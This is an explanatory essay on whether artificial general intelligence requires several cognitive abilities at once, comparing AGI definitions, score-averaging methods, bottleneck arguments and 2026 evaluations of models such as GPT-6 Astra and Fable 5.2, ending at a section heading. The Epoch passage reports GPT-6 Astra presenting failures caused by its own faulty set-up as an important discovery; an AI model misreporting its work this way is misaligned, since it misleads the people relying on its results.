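# Must artificial general intelligence advance on several cognitive abilities at once, and do those abilities compete?

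## What does it mean to say that AGI needs several abilities at once?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Such a system could hold a conversation, plan a trip, learn an unfamiliar job and handle problems nobody had prepared it for, whereas a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Researchers still define the range of tasks differently. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said he personally thought so too. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither specified a definition or a test, and no test is generally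 accepted.

Many definitions of AGI are lists of abilities. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists seven things that any plausible AGI must do, including learning from about as much experience as a person needs, acquiring new knowledge without losing the old, and recognizing what it does not know. This is a strong claim, because it means that a system lacking any one of the seven is not AGI. Writers often confuse it with the separate claim that improving one ability makes another worse. Judging either claim requires some understanding of how today's systems are made and what the lists contain.

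### How developers make a language model

The debate mostly concerns large language models, which are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how these models are trained and used. In pretraining, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, often with images and audio, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it gives the model broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes particular skills and habits. Developers train the model further on examples from one field, or let it attempt tasks and reward the good attempts, such as answers that people prefer or solutions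 to maths problems that a program can check. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before giving its answer, so the same parameters can produce a better answer by using more computation. All of a model's abilities draw on these parameters, training runs and computation, which is the basic reason to suspect that they might compete.

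Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a few hundred science questions with an answer key. Scores can be misleadingly high if the questions were in a model's training data, and systems often do worse in real work than their test results suggest. A single score also hides differences between a system's abilities. A system's profile is its set of scores on different abilities, and it is jagged when some scores are far above human level and others are far below. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of systems that solved graduate-level science problems but could not do basic housework through a robot.

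### Three ways to divide up general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and as skilled as that of an adult with a good education. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities to specify what this covers. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together, assuming that such tests draw on a common ability. The theory groups many narrow abilities, such as recalling a short sequence exactly, into a smaller number of broad ones. Above those is a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in all the scores.

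From the broad layer Hendrycks and his co-authors derive ten domains:

- mathematics
- reading and writing
- general knowledge
- speed
- on-the-spot reasoning
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval

Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues left motor skills and touch off the list because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or actuators.

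In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a different list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to name ten "faculties". Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. The paper's method is to give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system gets a separate score for each ability, equal to the share of people it outperforms, and these scores are not combined into a total.

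Burnell and colleagues present the list of ten abilities as a hypothesis. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in any one of them will be unable to do some things that most people can do, and they add that researchers still have to show how each ability bears on practical work. The measurements were also far from complete when the framework came out. In the accompanying announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named the five abilities that most lacked good tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

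The oldest of the three frameworks, Levels of AGI, has no fixed list of abilities. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, also at Google DeepMind, sort systems by performance and generality. Performance runs from "Emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through "Competent", at least the median of adults who have the skill, up to "Superhuman". Generality is either narrow or general. A Competent AGI has to reach the median on *most* cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to name a percentage, but they expect it to be very high and probably short of 100, since individual people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. They do require metacognitive abilities for generality. Being able to perform physical tasks makes a system more general, but a system doesn't need that ability, or a body, to be an AGI.

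*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that the best-known definitions of AGI measure different quantities, so the same system can pass under one and fail under another on the same evidence. The paper compares Levels of AGI, the Hendrycks definition and an approach from the AI researcher François Chollet, which is based on efficiency rather than a list of abilities.

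### Metacognition, physical grounding, temporal reasoning and efficiency

Four requirements come up again and again in arguments about what current systems lack.

Metacognition is a system's monitoring and control of its own thinking, including knowing what it does not know. A student uses it when she skips an exam question because she can tell she will not get it, then comes back to it at the end. Burnell and colleagues divide metacognition into knowledge of one's own abilities and limits, monitoring (such as judging how likely an answer is to be right), and control (such as changing strategy after noticing an error). In Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include the ability to learn new skills, which Burnell and colleagues later treat as a separate ability. The metacognition that Levels of AGI requires therefore includes learning, so evidence about self-knowledge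 alone does not settle whether a system meets the requirement.

Physical grounding is a link between a system's concepts and perception of, or action in, the physical world. Someone who has carried a full cup of coffee across a room knows how slowly to turn, but probably could not put it into words. A model trained only on text may correctly answer questions about spilling coffee without any such link, so a good score on written physics puzzles is weak evidence of grounding. Grounding also does not make a system general, since a robot that folds shirts well may be able to do nothing else. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that neither grounding nor a larger stock of tasks is enough, because a general system must also acquire competence that it lacks.

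Temporal reasoning is reasoning about order, duration and change. *Nature's Insight* (2025) describes its subject as how events unfold, including which ones depend on others. A cook uses temporal reasoning when starting the sauce before the pasta because the sauce takes half an hour and the pasta takes ten minutes. It differs from long memory, which would let the cook recall a recipe from last month, and from learning after deployment, which would let the cook make the sauce better over time.

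Efficiency is performance per unit of some resource:

efficiency = performance ÷ resource used

Suppose two students get the same mark in chemistry, one after ten hours of study and the other after fifty. The first is five times as efficient in hours, but if she also paid for an expensive tutor, she may be less efficient in money. Efficiency is the ratio of performance to a resource used, so it can be measured only once the resource is specified. For an AI system, the resource might be training data, compute, time, memory or cost. Efficiency can also rise while performance stays the same, because the system has become cheaper to run. It is therefore a way of scoring abilities such as memory and reasoning, rather than another ability to list beside them.

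Burnell and colleagues leave response speed, the most familiar kind of efficiency, out of their ten abilities and recommend measuring it across all of them. Speed depends partly on thinking, since a better strategy reaches the answer sooner, but also on the hardware and the network connection. Hendrycks and colleagues instead give speed a tenth of the total score. Chollet goes further and, as *Physical AI* summarises him, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how hard the new situations are. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach raises an objection that rests on a similar intuition, that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet. Musser reports it in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026.

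The frameworks treat the four requirements very differently:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | No domain of its own; resisting false recall comes under memory retrieval | One of the ten | Prerequisite |
| Physical grounding | Motor skills and touch excluded; judging whether a video is physically plausible comes under visual processing | Spread over several abilities, such as motor control under generation and intuitive physics under problem solving | Adds generality; not a prerequisite |
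| Temporal reasoning | No domain of its own; appears in a few common-sense questions | Part of problem solving | Not singled out |
| Efficiency | Speed is one of the ten | Speed measured separately | Not part of the levels |

No row contains a full requirement in all three columns. The claim that AGI needs these four abilities therefore goes beyond the frameworks and requires a separate argument.

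### Necessity, simultaneity and competition

The statement that AGI needs several abilities at once can mean at least three things.

The claim that an AGI must have every ability on a list can mean two things. An ability may be necessary by definition, as a full score in every domain is for Hendrycks and his co-authors. Or it may be necessary as a means, because a system without it could never manage the tasks that count toward AGI. Morris and colleagues make this distinction when they discuss robots. They leave a body out of the definition but allow that a system may need one to build up the world knowledge that some purely mental tasks require. Experiments can refute only the second kind of claim, by producing a system that does the tasks without the ability. Whether to accept the first kind depends on how useful the definition is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds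 a view that challenges both kinds of list. In Musser's account, he argues that language is a special task whose mastery opens the way to the others, and that AGI therefore arrived with the first large language models.

Simultaneity is the claim that the abilities must advance together and that developers cannot add them one at a time. Abilities can be used together without being acquired together, though their joint use makes the claim seem somewhat plausible at first. Following a film, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe, takes hearing, sight and working memory in combination. A string quartet also needs four players at once, but they may have learned their instruments decades apart. *Levels of AGI* leaves room for abilities to arrive in sequence, and Morris and colleagues worry that the order could affect safety, since a system that became expert in chemical engineering before it could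 reason well about ethics might be dangerous.

Abilities compete when improving one weakens another. This can be tested only if resources stay fixed. If a developer doubles the training budget and a model improves at both reasoning and vision, the two may still compete, because the larger budget could have hidden the trade-off. Uneven abilities are not necessarily a sign of competition. A model may be poor at judging durations just because nobody trained it to, in which case teaching it might not weaken its other abilities.

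None of the three claims implies either of the others. Necessity holds for a British driving licence, which requires both a theory test and a road test, but learners take the tests one after the other, and studying road signs does not make anyone's steering worse. Simultaneity would hold for a robot whose sight and grip improve only when engineers train them in the same run, because each provides training material for the other. Those two abilities help each other, though, and an AGI that worked entirely through text might need neither. Competition holds between shot-putting and distance running, because bulk helps a shot-putter and slows a runner. But nobody has to excel at both to be a fine athlete, and someone who wanted both careers could pursue one and then the other.

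## Can strength in one ability make up for weakness in another?

The claim that AGI needs every ability on a list treats those abilities like exams that must all be passed. If strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another, as a good mark in one exam offsets a bad mark in another on some courses, a system could be generally intelligent despite a poor score somewhere. Compensation is not possible when the weak ability is a bottleneck, meaning that it limits the whole system however strong the other abilities are.

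Under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, a system needs full marks in all ten domains to be an AGI. Systems that fall short are scored by a simple average, so a point gained in any domain makes up for a point lost in any other.

### What an average assumes

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are OpenAI models from 2023 and 2025. Expressed as a percentage of the points available in each domain, their scores were:

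| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **27** | **57** |

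The total score more than doubled, although three of the ten domain scores did not change. Memory storage stayed at zero because neither model could carry what it learned in one session into the next.

An arithmetic mean of the ten scores gives ten extra points the same weight in any ability. A system that goes from 90 to 100 in general knowledge therefore counts as having made as much progress as one that goes from 0 to 10 in memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall with a zero in memory storage, and still have a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

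### A stricter average

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores but changes how they combine. He uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores and n is the number of abilities. The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. A lower p allows less compensation. At p = 1 the result is the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, because 1/p has no value there, but as p approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the scores' product. At p = −1 the formula averages the reciprocals of the scores, so the weakest abilities affect the result most, because a tiny score has a huge reciprocal. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the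 lowest score.

Two abilities with scores of 90 and 10 show how much the choice matters:

| p | Type of mean | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| 0 | Geometric | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| −∞ | Lowest score | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for the two models come from Fourati, except those in the bottom row, which follow from the zeros in the models' profiles. His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is a point higher than the one Hendrycks and colleagues published.

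Fourati thinks the lowest score is too blunt a measure, because it rises only when the worst ability improves, and that the arithmetic mean is too generous. He instead averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. This gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%, compared with 58% for GPT-5 under the arithmetic mean. He concludes that the usual score greatly overstates progress towards AGI.

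The 24% depends on a hidden choice, which is easiest to see by working out GPT-5's geometric mean by hand. As fractions, its nine scores above zero multiply to

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.00726

The tenth score is the zero for memory storage. Multiplying by zero would wipe out everything else, so Fourati replaces any zero with a tiny floor of 0.000001. The product becomes 0.00000000726 and its tenth root is about 0.153, or 15%. (If one domain were a point higher, as his total of 58 implies, the answer would round to the published 16%.)

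If the floor is 1% instead, the product is 0.0000726, its tenth root is about 0.386, and GPT-5 scores 39%. Fourati's averaged score also rises, from 24% to about 36%. With ten abilities and a single zero, every tenfold increase in the floor raises the geometric mean by about 26%, yet a test with a few dozen questions could never distinguish an ability of 1% from one of one in a million. The floor, meant as a technicality, therefore determines whether GPT-5 looks about a sixth of the way to AGI or more than a third.

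Fourati's published floor of 0.000001 must be a millionth of full marks, because only the 0-to-1 scale in his appendix reproduces the 16% geometric mean for GPT-5. On the 0-to-100 scale in his main formula, the floor would be a hundred-millionth of full marks and GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 10%.

The result also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within domains, GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if every subskill has equal weight, because the model scored zero on one small part of the domain. Its auditory score drops from 60% to nearly zero. A longer list of abilities gives more chances of a zero, so a strict enough rule can give almost any system a very low score.

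Fourati compares his scores with two outside benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, which is closer to his 24% for the model than to 58%. GPT-4 scored roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, which is close to his 7%. This is weak support, because benchmark designers choose how hard to make the tasks, and a different choice would have matched some other average.

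His general conclusion is more convincing than his exact numbers. He simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. The arithmetic mean rises by only three points, while the geometric mean rises to about 54%, from 15% with the tiny floor or 39% with the larger one. If weak abilities do hold back strong ones, developers should work on the weakest first, whichever floor is used.

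### Chains, clusters and workarounds

Whether weak abilities do hold back strong ones is a question about how minds and jobs work, and no formula for averaging can answer it. The economist Michael Kremer gave one reason to expect bottlenecks in his O-ring model of production, published in 1993. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model's simplest form, a job has n steps, each with a quality q between 0 and 1, and

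output = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If nine steps of a ten-step job are perfect and the tenth has a quality of 0.5, the job loses half its value. If the tenth has a quality of zero, the job loses all of it. Small improvements to every step add up quickly, since the job yields about 11% of its full value when every step is at 0.8 and about 60% when every step is at 0.95. The geometric mean is the nth root of the same product, so it ranks profiles exactly as the O-ring model does.

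Kremer assumed that quantity cannot replace quality within a step. For example, three mediocre surgeons cannot replace one good one. This is less true of AI, because a model that succeeds at a step half the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Repeated attempts help only if someone, or the model itself, can tell which one worked.

The O-ring model also multiplies steps rather than abilities, and a system may have more than one way to complete a step. Hendrycks and colleagues call some of these alternatives "capability contortions". For example, a model with no long-term memory can use a long context window, which lets it take in a great deal of text at once. A programmer gives it the entire codebase at the start of every session, and it works as though it remembered the project. A model that misremembers facts can look them up with a search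 tool. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. Long contexts take a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and in their view the method fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes a way to distinguish a brittle workaround from real compensation. Evaluators would run the same tasks with the support intact, then damaged, then removed. In Reynolds's hypothetical example, a system whose scores fall from 80% to 70% to 65% has an ability that the support improves, while one whose scores fall from 80% to 45% to 20% was relying on the support for nearly everything. However, someone with very poor eyesight would also fail a reading test without her glasses, and nobody would conclude that she cannot read. Dependence on a support matters when the support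 might be missing or might stop working as the task gets bigger.

The test belongs to a broader theory. Biologists often think of a species as a set of traits kept together by mechanisms such as reproduction. Reynolds likewise thinks of general intelligence as a cluster of abilities plus the mechanisms that hold them together. When stress impairs a person's working memory, she may focus on fewer things or rely more on what she already knows. Some compensation is therefore part of intelligence. On this view, an evaluator should worry about weakness in an ability that many others depend on, or about a profile of abilities that does not persist after a day's delay or a change in the wording of the questions.

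Reynolds accordingly wants to weight each ability by how central it is, rather than equally. His example gives 14% to reasoning and 6% to speed, based largely on how strongly each ability is associated with the general factor in people. But memory storage gets only 7%, down from 10%, even though his leading example of a disqualifying weakness is a system that cannot store anything. These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%. The problem is probably that the weights rely on human data. Almost everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories, so differences between test-takers are poor evidence about a mind that can't. Reynolds accepts that experiments on AI systems, in which researchers weaken one ability and see what else suffers, should eventually replace his weights.

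### Minds with something missing

The best-known argument that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another is based on people with severe impairments. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) propose a "Helen-Hawking" model of AGI, named after Helen Keller, the deaf and blind author, and Stephen Hawking, the physicist who was almost completely paralysed for most of his adult life. Such an AGI thinks as well as a person but lacks sharp senses and dexterity. It still needs some contact with the world, though a screen, keyboard and mouse could be enough.

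Helen Keller is a serious problem for strict averages, because any measure of general intelligence that puts her roughly level with GPT-5 is flawed. An idealised Keller would score 100% in eight of the ten domains and zero in visual and auditory processing. (A real deaf-blind person would lose more points, because much of the working-memory test uses pictures and sounds.) Her arithmetic mean is 80%. With Fourati's floor her geometric mean is 6%, well below GPT-5's, and his averaged score gives her about 28%, only slightly above GPT-5's 24%.

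The obvious fix is to take sight and hearing off the list, but then the important decision is what to include, and each ability needs its own argument. Voss and Jovanović still consider some abilities essential, including short-term and long-term memory, learning in real time, and metacognition. Their two examples also don't show that a mind could develop with no physical grounding, because Keller learned language through touch and Hawking grew up able-bodied.

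Memory is a harder case. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He could still hold a conversation and scored above average on intelligence tests, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. Most of us would call him intelligent, but few would say he could learn an unfamiliar job, which is one of the things an AGI is supposed to do.

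### What uneven systems could and couldn't do in 2026

The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-5, but their abilities are still uneven. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. Other gaps are much wider, such as on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, where Fable 5.2, the next version, scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

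One of these uneven systems, Fable 5.2, solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Hindustan Times covered another project, in which an Anthropic engineer asked it to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, it coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other helpers for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop. This project is evidence against the idea that workarounds for memory must fail on tasks that take more than a few days. Software is a favourable case, though, because the code is a record of the work so far, and a program's failure to run shows that something is wrong.

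Research is less forgiving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how often its AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, completed research work inside the company. From March to October their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied a great deal with the kind of work:

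| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure are from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers giving the agents different tasks.

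The low rates don't necessarily show a bottleneck, since writing that code may just be harder than watching a training run. Different tasks failing for the same reason would be better evidence of one. The researchers' comments are more helpful. Some complained that the agents lack "research taste", according to Infobae, and those who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. When they described its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant. So people usually made up for the agents' weaknesses.

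Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it. One task was a small experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra allowed those models so little text for their answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. More skill in coding or statistics would not have corrected that conclusion, because the agent needed to consider whether its own set-up had caused the failures.

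Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores across the many benchmarks in Epoch's index. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom: it can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

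Fable 5.2 also has gaps. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick judges that it is "almost" AGI, by which he means an AI that matches most human experts on most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He asked it to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the finished website, which covers 35 works and would have taken people months to make. But the first version was accurate and dull, and the second was a children's game. The model noticed none of the problems by itself, though it fixed each one within minutes when Mollick complained.

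Mollick saw something similar when he had Fable write an original research paper. Fable chose a good question about the cost of registering a company, found the data and designed a clever study. But it responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything, so the paper ran to 182 pages. Mollick chose these projects himself and did not score them against human work, so they illustrate the problem but do not measure it, though they resemble the failures Epoch described. In both cases the model had the skill to do better but did not detect that its work was poor. Burnell and colleagues call a similar ability metacognitive monitoring. The model's other strengths did not make up for this weakness, and it needed an hour of Mollick's attention to produce something close to publishable.

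### Useful without being general

A system can have serious weaknesses and still be worth paying for. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to data analysis, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index launched and 16.1% eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A client whose project is among the 16.1% is unaffected by the agent's failures on the others. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point with the iPhone, which earns billions without being generally intelligent.

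The freelance projects also include a case where a strong ability hid a weak one without making up for it. In an architecture job, GPT-5.5 generated an attractive picture of a building, but the three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to show was flawed. AI judges rated GPT-5.5's work almost three times too highly overall, and The Decoder explains that catching this flaw required opening the file and inspecting the geometry.

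A system needs to do more to be general than to be useful, but it doesn't necessarily need every ability on a list. If an AGI has to manage most cognitive tasks, as Morris and colleagues propose, then lacking an ability disqualifies a system only when many tasks depend on that ability and can't be done well enough another way. Sharp hearing probably isn't required, since most intellectual work can be done in writing. Learning that lasts is a much better candidate for a requirement, because people get good at almost any job by doing it. Noticing one's own mistakes is another, although the evidence for it comes from a small number of tasks and the models are improving quickly. Epoch had already dropped one of its tasks, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

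Some researchers think jagged profiles make generality less important than it used to be. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, said in February 2026 that it had become "meaningless" to think of AI reaching human level, because the same systems will be very weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands. According to Das in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*, Bengio concluded that scientists should test for each dangerous ability individually. A model that helps someone break into a power station's computers is still dangerous even if it is bad at remembering last week's conversation.

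## Must the abilities be built together, or can they be added one at a time?

Even if an AGI must be able to retain what it learns and notice its own mistakes, developers might still be able to add those abilities to existing systems one at a time. The simultaneity claim is that the abilities must be built together. Researchers disagree about this because they disagree about whether abilities come from a single integrated design, a single learning process, or separate pieces of engineering.

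### Parts of one design

Ben Goertzel's theory of cognitive synergy is the best-known explanation of why the abilities belong together. In his account, a mind has several kinds of memory, such as memory for facts, skills and events, and each has its own learning process. Each process regularly gets stuck, usually because there are too many possibilities to search through. Synergy occurs when another process helps it continue. For example, someone looking for lost keys could reason about every place in the house where they might be, but remembering that she came in through the garage last night narrows the search to one room.

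Goertzel concludes that a system missing one important piece might perform far worse than the proportion of finished pieces suggests. If so, developers could be close to AGI and see little sign of it in their test results.

Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) also argue for integration in *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, a survey that draws on AI, neuroscience and psychology. They say AGI must come from perception, embodiment and grounded reasoning working together. They argue that language models lack persistent memory, a body and a model of themselves because they learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In their view, these limits are in the architecture, so adding parameters will not help, and neither will post-training, which refines behaviour without changing the architecture.

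However, Qureshi and colleagues favour a modular architecture. One of their examples is a "society of mind" in which specialised agents talk to each other in ordinary language. Different teams could build those agents in different years. The survey therefore supports using the abilities together, but not the claim that they must be developed at the same time.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a plan that comes closer to building the abilities together. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes it as one system that would learn how the world works by watching and listening, and another that would act and learn from the consequences. In theory, each could train the other. But Meta built an early version in stages. It trained V-JEPA 2 first on more than a million hours of internet video, then on about 62 hours of robot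 footage. A robot using the resulting model could move objects it had never seen before.

A system that performed well across all the abilities, even though its parts were developed separately, would be evidence against the integration view. So would a steady gain from each added part, because Goertzel's version predicts that much of the benefit arrives only when the last parts are in place. GPT-5 already fits that prediction poorly, because it was excellent at mathematics but had no lasting memory. Goertzel could reply that GPT-5 was not an AGI and that synergy matters most for the remaining progress toward one. No partial system can refute that reply, so the strongest form of the theory is hard to test before someone builds an AGI.

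### One learning process

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton think that nobody needs to design each ability separately. In "Reward is enough" (2021), they propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as ways of getting more reward. In one of their examples, a squirrel whose only goal is to get more food has to recognise good nuts, control its body, plan where to bury the nuts, and remember where they are. They suggest that a powerful enough agent in a rich enough environment could develop general intelligence by learning, through trial and error, to get more reward.

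Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" had already made a historical argument for general methods. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers began by building in what people knew about the task. This helped for a while, but simpler methods based on search and learning did better once computers became fast enough. From this perspective, designing and installing each ability separately looks like the same mistake. The abilities may still appear at different times, just as a squirrel can learn to climb before it learns to hide food.

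In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a small-scale example of reward producing abilities that nobody specifically taught. It took a pretrained language model and rewarded it for correct final answers, without showing it any examples of good reasoning. The model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a hard high-school mathematics competition. Its chains of reasoning grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps. But R1-Zero had already learned from human writing during pretraining, so reward was not enough by itself. It also mixed languages in its reasoning, which DeepSeek fixed with further training.

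People often treat scaling up language models as an application of the Bitter Lesson, but Sutton is sceptical. He argued in 2025 that these models imitate what people write when they should learn from the consequences of their own actions. LeCun also doubts that scaling them will be enough for human-level AI. Transformer points out, though, that there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

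The single-source view would be hard to defend if an ability stayed near zero through repeated increases in training, then appeared as soon as someone built a special mechanism for it. Lasting memory may be such an ability. Even then, a supporter could say that the learning process was too weak or the environment not rich enough, because the view sets no threshold for "sufficiently powerful".

### Filling the gaps

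*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) treats AGI as a list of remaining problems. It goes through the domains in which GPT-5 lost points under the definition in *A Definition of AGI*, which Khoja co-wrote, and estimates how large an advance each gap requires. The smallest is "business-as-usual" research and engineering. The next is a standard breakthrough, comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024. The largest is a paradigm shift, on the scale of pretrained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

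They expect only lasting memory, or continual learning, to need more than business as usual, and they think a standard breakthrough would be enough. They attribute the large companies' weaker voice models to low priority, since Sesame AI, a small startup, had better ones. They also consider false recall tractable, because Anthropic's models made things up much less often than OpenAI's did. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% under the definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

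The essay gives an example of how one gap can cause another. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given text descriptions of the puzzles instead of images. An engineer found that enlarging a set of grid puzzles, without changing their logic, made models much worse at them. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the models could reason well enough but had trouble seeing the puzzles. If that's right, developers could improve the reasoning score by working on vision alone.

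The essay is less persuasive about intuitive physics. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible. The essay predicts that this will improve because general progress is "a tide that lifts many boats". This is the single-source view again, and it offers no plan for improving intuitive physics in particular.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a shorter list in February 2026. He wants systems that can plan over long periods, keep learning after release, and perform consistently instead of winning olympiad medals while failing elementary maths (Observer, 2026). He expected AGI in five to eight years and said it would show "true creativity", including coming up with the right scientific questions. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes an earlier interview in which he listed reasoning,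 planning and long-term memory, and also complained about inconsistency. Reasoning is missing from the February list, as one would expect if developers were filling the gaps one at a time. This is only weak evidence, because these were spoken remarks and he may not have meant either list to be complete.

Consistency is a strange item on such a list because it describes how all of a system's abilities behave across many tasks, so nobody can add it as a separate component. The gap-filling view would be weaker if systems got full marks on every separate ability but still failed at jobs that required several at once, or if repairing one ability kept damaging something else.

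### The order in which language models gained abilities

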